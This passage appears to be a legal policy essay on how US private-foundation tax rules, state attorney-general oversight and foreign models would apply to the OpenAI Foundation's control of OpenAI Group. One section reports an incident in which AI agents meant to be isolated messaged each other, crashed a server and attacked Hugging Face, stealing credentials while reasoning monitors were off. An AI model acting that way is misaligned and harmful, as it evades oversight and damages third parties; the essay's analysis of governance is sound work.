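If the Class N stock has all the votes, the Foundation's ordinary shares are nonvoting stock, which it can keep without limit unless disqualified persons have more than 20% of the votes. The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 1303021* (2013) let another foundation keep its nonvoting shares for that reason. Disqualified persons would have no votes at OpenAI Group because the Foundation would have them all, so the Foundation could keep its entire $140.2 billion of equity. Its excess holdings would be four-fifths of the Class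 N stock.

| Situation | Foundation's votes | What is excess | First tax each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares elect the board, Class N ignored | 26% | 6 points of equity, about $32 billion | about $3.2 billion |
| Class N elects the whole board | 100% | four-fifths of the Class N stock | 8% of the value of the Class N stock |
| As above, but the Foundation sells all its equity | 100% | four-fifths of the Class N stock | 8% of the value of the Class N stock |
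| Foundation gives up Class N, and ordinary shares elect the board | 26% | 6 points, unless outsiders have effective control | about $3.2 billion, or none |
| As above, but the Foundation also sells 6 points | 20% | none | none |

The table assumes that disqualified persons have no votes.

Selling equity would therefore not reduce the excess. The Class N stock would be difficult to value, because nobody trades it and most of its value comes from control of the company. If the IRS valued it at $10 billion, the first tax would be $800 million a year and the second $16 billion. If the IRS counted only the stock's claim on profits, the tax might be trivial. Even then, the Foundation could not safely rely on paying a small annual tax to keep control, because the second tax exists to make foundations get rid of the excess.

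Reducing the Foundation's right to appoint directors wouldn't be enough by itself. If the Class N stock elected a fifth of the board and the ordinary shares elected the rest, the Foundation would have 20% of the votes through Class N and 26% of the other 80%, or 40.8% in total. It would also have to give up the votes on its ordinary shares. It could then keep its equity and the right to choose one director in five, but it would be far from controlling the board.

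The Foundation would not qualify for the Newman's Own exception, although its Class N stock might count as 100% of the voting stock. The payments the exception requires to the Foundation would leave little for the other shareholders, who own 74% of the equity. The Foundation would also fail the condition on overlapping boards. At the restructuring, seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI planned for only one of them to leave that board within a year.

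### Is OpenAI a functionally related business?

The Foundation's best reply would be that OpenAI Group's work itself advances the charity's purpose, so none of this matters. The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits everyone, and OpenAI Group has the same mission in its charter. The Foundation's 2024 tax return lists the company's work among the charity's accomplishments, including safety research, a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory and free access to the o1-mini model.

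This argument is serious because a charity that wants to influence how people build powerful AI may need to build it, just as a charity that wants to run a good school has to teach. If the IRS accepted the broad reading of "substantially related" that tax planners favour, the Foundation could argue that building AI qualifies.

OpenAI Group also sells AI to consumers and businesses much as its competitors do, which makes it harder to argue that the business is related to the charitable purpose. Under the rules on unrelated business income, an activity counts as related only if it contributes importantly to that purpose, apart from the money it brings in. If a charity runs the activity on a larger scale than its purpose requires, the extra part is unrelated. OpenAI could reply that it needs the sales to pay for research, but the rules don't count a need for income. A better argument would be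 that wide use of its products is itself the benefit to humanity.

The company's own rules make this harder. Not For Private Gain notes that directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests only in decisions about safety and security. Taylor also emphasises that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy. Eldar and Orberg distinguish businesses that charities control for income from those they control to keep the business faithful to a mission. OpenAI Group plainly serves both purposes, but the functionally related exception covers only the second.

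The argument would probably succeed for a company that did only safety research and gave the results away. It seems more likely to fail than succeed for OpenAI Group as it is now, and the Foundation would be unwise to rely on it without first getting an IRS ruling.

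## What the law should do about charities that control AI companies

In 1969, Congress treated a foundation's control of a business as a danger to the charity, because donors could use that control for their own benefit and running a company could distract trustees from giving money away. Not For Private Gain instead describes the charity's control of OpenAI as a protection for the public, because directors who answered only to shareholders would have less reason to hold back a dangerous AI model.

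If Congress's fears about foundations owning businesses apply to OpenAI, the law should separate the charity from the company. But if *Not For Private Gain* is right, separating them would remove one of the few bodies that have a duty to the public and can stop a release. The choice depends largely on whether the charity uses that power, and there is now some evidence about this.

### Leave it to the state attorneys general

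A public charity can already control almost any company, and state attorneys general are mainly responsible for checking that the charity uses this control for its mission. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and in Delaware the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

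The best argument for this approach is what the attorneys general achieved in 2025. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but under pressure from Delaware and California, the company kept the nonprofit in control. Delaware also hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, which partly answers Aguilar and Bracy's complaint that no independent appraiser confirmed the price. Section 4943 would have undercut the states' efforts, since it would probably have forced a private foundation to give up most of the Class N stock.

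Apart from the right to appoint the company's board, these are the main conditions on control in the California Attorney General's memorandum, most of which Delaware also announced:

- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
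- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of the Class N stock.
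- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year, and its senior staff must meet California's officials every quarter.

An ordinary shareholder with 26% of a company would have nothing like these powers. But California has no veto and can only use the 21 days to go to court. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI has never said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, and that the contract setting out the committee's approval right is secret. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

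Eldar and Ørberg add that states often enforce charity law weakly because they lack money and staff. California, however, has been willing to act. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety. Just over a year later, he sued the Foundation and the company over a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards.

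The lawsuit is weaker evidence for charity oversight than it looks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which California could also use against a company that no charity controls. The state sued after the harm, and one of the defendants is the charity that was supposed to help prevent it.

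Some critics want federal regulators involved too. EyesOnOpenAI, Aguilar and Bracy's coalition of more than 50 organisations, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's stock market listing or attach conditions until the company discloses the risks of its governance. Disclosure would help investors understand what they are buying, but it would not improve the Foundation's oversight of the company.

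### How the charity's control has worked so far

The nonprofit's control of OpenAI faced its hardest test in 2023, before the restructuring, when its board dismissed Altman as chief executive. In Eldar and Ørberg's account, the board objected to his commercial approach, but Microsoft, which then had a 49% economic stake, intervened. Altman returned and most of the directors lost their seats. The board had full legal control and was formally independent of Microsoft, but it lost because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and Microsoft could have hired OpenAI's staff.

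The evidence from after the restructuring is more encouraging. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said that its requests for information had caused delays at other times, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the control is real, though OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or why.

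Then came the cyberattack. Not For Private Gain (2026) put together a timeline in its September update:

- **12 May:** AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages on an improvised message board.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
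- **Mid-July:** About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They stole credentials and copied private code.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It had taken a week to realise this.

OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors which read its models' reasoning were not running during these tests.

The models were still being tested, so the power to halt releases was of little use. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI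 that "ensures safety".

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said the committee would oversee its investigation. In August the company promised to add safeguards and to slow training while it did so. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to its board. These are sensible steps, but OpenAI took them only after the attack.

The attack suggests that a committee of part-time directors can't supervise a company like OpenAI without staff of its own. It doesn't show that control by a charity makes a company less safe. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, and no charity controls Meta.

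### Apply some of the private foundation rules

Congress could extend some private foundation rules, but not section 4943, to public charities that control companies. Aprill asks whether the OpenAI Foundation should count as a public charity and has concerns about some of the current rules for both kinds of charity. Critics of OpenAI complain mostly about how little the Foundation gives away and who sits on its board.

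In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about 0.5% of its stake in OpenAI, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. A private foundation must pay out about 5% a year.

Without dividends, the Foundation would have to sell about 5% of its shares each year to pay out that much. Its stake would fall from 26% of the equity to about 16% after ten years, if the company issued no new shares. The Foundation would still appoint the whole board. The sales would not threaten its status as a public charity if it gave the money away at once.

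Most charities with a fast-growing asset could reasonably argue that they should be free to wait to sell, because their shares might be worth far more later. OpenAI could make the same argument, but it is weaker for OpenAI's charity because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, money for protecting society against AI's risks will do more good now than in ten years.

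Overlapping boards are a more serious problem for control. According to the critics' review *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, do not sit on the company's board. The Foundation's main power is choosing that board, and the other nine would have to dismiss themselves or their colleagues to use it. In 2025 *Not For Private Gain* warned that if such directors are loyal mainly to the company, this power mostly protects the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. California's remedy is to train the directors annually on their duties to each board, with the training given by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

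Congress has already written a stricter rule. Under the Newman's Own exception, most of a foundation's directors must be people who are not directors or officers of the company. The OpenAI Foundation would need six of its 11 directors to meet that test, four more than do now.

The Foundation could give other directors the same right Kolter has to attend the company's meetings and see its papers. This would address the best argument for overlapping boards, which is that outsiders find out too late what a company is doing. A majority of separate directors seems the easiest change in this section to justify, because it would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to sell anything.

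### Allow control, but keep investors off the charity's board

Eldar and Ørberg think American law focuses too much on donors and too little on investors. In their view, the two reasons for a charity to control a company, income and mission, carry different risks.

A charity may control a company for the income, in which case the company is run like any other business and the charity spends the profits. Carlsberg, Rolex and the drug maker Novo Nordisk work this way. The risk is that the company keeps reinvesting its profits and little money reaches the people the charity exists to help.

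Or a charity may want the company itself to carry out a mission that a profit-seeking owner would neglect. Greyston Bakery in New York, for instance, hires people without interviews or background checks. But the company may drop the mission to make more money, especially if it depends on outside investors.

Denmark once had the same problem that worried the US Treasury in 1965. A government survey found that 64.4% of Danish foundations that owned businesses distributed nothing in 1982. Denmark responded by requiring these foundations to get a reasonable income from their businesses and use it for their purposes, rather than by limiting what they could own. A regulator enforces this and can remove board members. In one case, it told a foundation to use its power as sole shareholder to get more from a company that had paid out only 6% of its surplus.

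The Novo Nordisk Foundation is an example of what such a system permits. It has 28% of Novo Nordisk's equity and 77% of the votes, which is quite close to the OpenAI Foundation's position. An American private foundation could not have kept those votes. In the 1990s and 2000s, when the company was losing ground to competitors, the foundation refused to give up control in a merger. The company kept working on a type of diabetes and obesity drug that several rivals had abandoned, and it became Europe's largest drug maker.

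One success doesn't prove much. Britain's Wellcome Trust also controlled a drug company, but its trustees decided that depending on one business was too risky. They sold the last of their shares in 1995, and the trust is now one of Europe's largest charities.

British law also recognises both of Eldar and Ørberg's models. Charities can own trading companies for income. Since 2016 the law has also clearly allowed them to make social investments, which are meant both to earn a return and to further the charity's mission. The Charity Commission, their regulator, can investigate a charity and remove its trustees.

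Eldar and Ørberg would let American charities, including private foundations, own companies for income if those companies had to pass a reasonable share of their profits to the charity. Companies owned for a mission would face closer supervision. In both cases, nobody with a financial stake in the company could sit on the charity's board, and the charity would have to disclose the company's outside investors. The proposal would loosen the rules for private foundations but tighten them for public charities such as the OpenAI Foundation.

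The case for relaxing the limit is strong for a brewery or a watchmaker but weaker for an AI company. Eldar and Ørberg say charities choose the income model because it gives them steady cash, which a company that needs as much capital as OpenAI can't provide for now.

Supervising the mission would also be much harder. Danish regulators don't overrule a company's business decisions, but releasing an AI model is both a business and a safety decision. Judging whether a new model is safe is also a different kind of task from dealing with misspent money, the subject of the British cases that Eldar and Ørberg cite, such as one about a charity that spent heavily on luxury travel. Eldar and Ørberg accept that nobody can easily certify that a company is developing AI responsibly, and they doubt that American regulators could enforce even the rules on income.

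Keeping investors off the board would help, but, as Eldar and Ørberg recognise, it would not have saved the board in 2023. It would also still allow customers to be directors. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026, run companies that buy a lot from OpenAI.

It is also unclear how Eldar and Ørberg's proposal would treat OpenAI. They wrote the article before the restructuring took effect, and added in a note that the restructuring seems to move OpenAI from the mission model towards the income model. If regulators agreed, OpenAI could face lighter supervision because it had moved away from its mission, which would be perverse. Since the proposal allows a company to fit both models, it would be better to apply both sets of duties.

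### What trusts can already do

An owner who plans ahead can also avoid section 4943 fairly easily. The founder of the clothing company Patagonia gave all the votes to a perpetual purpose trust, which exists to serve a purpose rather than named people. The right to 98% of the profits went to the Holdfast Collective, a tax-exempt social welfare organisation. Neither is a private foundation, so the limit doesn't apply. Eldar and Ørberg point out that no rule requires a company with this structure to pass any income to the nonprofit. It is hard to defend a law that forbids the Novo Nordisk arrangement but allows this one.

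Anthropic also separates control from financial interest. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock with significant rights over who sits on the company's board and over major corporate decisions. The trust has only a limited economic interest, so it has little to gain from a higher share price.

If delaying a model took 1% off OpenAI's value, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on the equity it held at the end of 2025. The Foundation also has a warrant that pays out only after a very large rise in the share price, which gives it another reason to avoid delays. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this financial interest could bias the safety committee towards speed. Eldar and Ørberg miss this problem because they focus on outside investors, whereas here the charity itself has the financial interest.

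### How the rules would treat Ford and OpenAI

The same rule can have very different effects on the Ford Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation, because the Ford Foundation had money in Ford Motor but no control over it, while the OpenAI Foundation has money in OpenAI and also controls it.

| Rule | Ford Foundation in 1955 | OpenAI Foundation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4943 | Would have to sell nearly all its shares, because the Ford family had all the votes | Could probably keep its ordinary shares but would have to give up four-fifths of the Class N stock |
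| 5% payout | Would need large dividends from a board the family chose, or buyers for nonvoting shares | Would have to sell about 5% of its shares a year but would keep control |
| No investors on the charity's board | Henry Ford II would have to leave | Any director with shares in the company would have to leave |

The second column assumes that the 1969 law had already existed, and the third assumes that Congress or the IRS had made the OpenAI Foundation subject to each rule.

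Section 4943 would have made the Ford Foundation diversify, which is roughly what it chose to do anyway. It would let the OpenAI Foundation keep its risky investment but end its control of OpenAI. Ford's trustees wanted nearly the opposite from their sale, and control is the part of the arrangement that Not For Private Gain treats as most important to keep.

The OpenAI Foundation could follow the Ford Foundation's example by selling its ordinary shares, while keeping the Class N stock. It would then be more like Anthropic's trust, with less to lose from delaying a model. But the income from investing the proceeds could bring it under section 4943, so current law gives it a reason to keep the shares that could bias its judgement.

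Congress could exempt stock from the limit on business holdings if it carries votes but little claim on profits, as long as most of the charity's directors have no ties to the company. The Treasury officials of 1965 would have objected that a family could use such an exemption to keep its company for generations, so Congress could deny it to any charity whose donors or directors own shares in the company.
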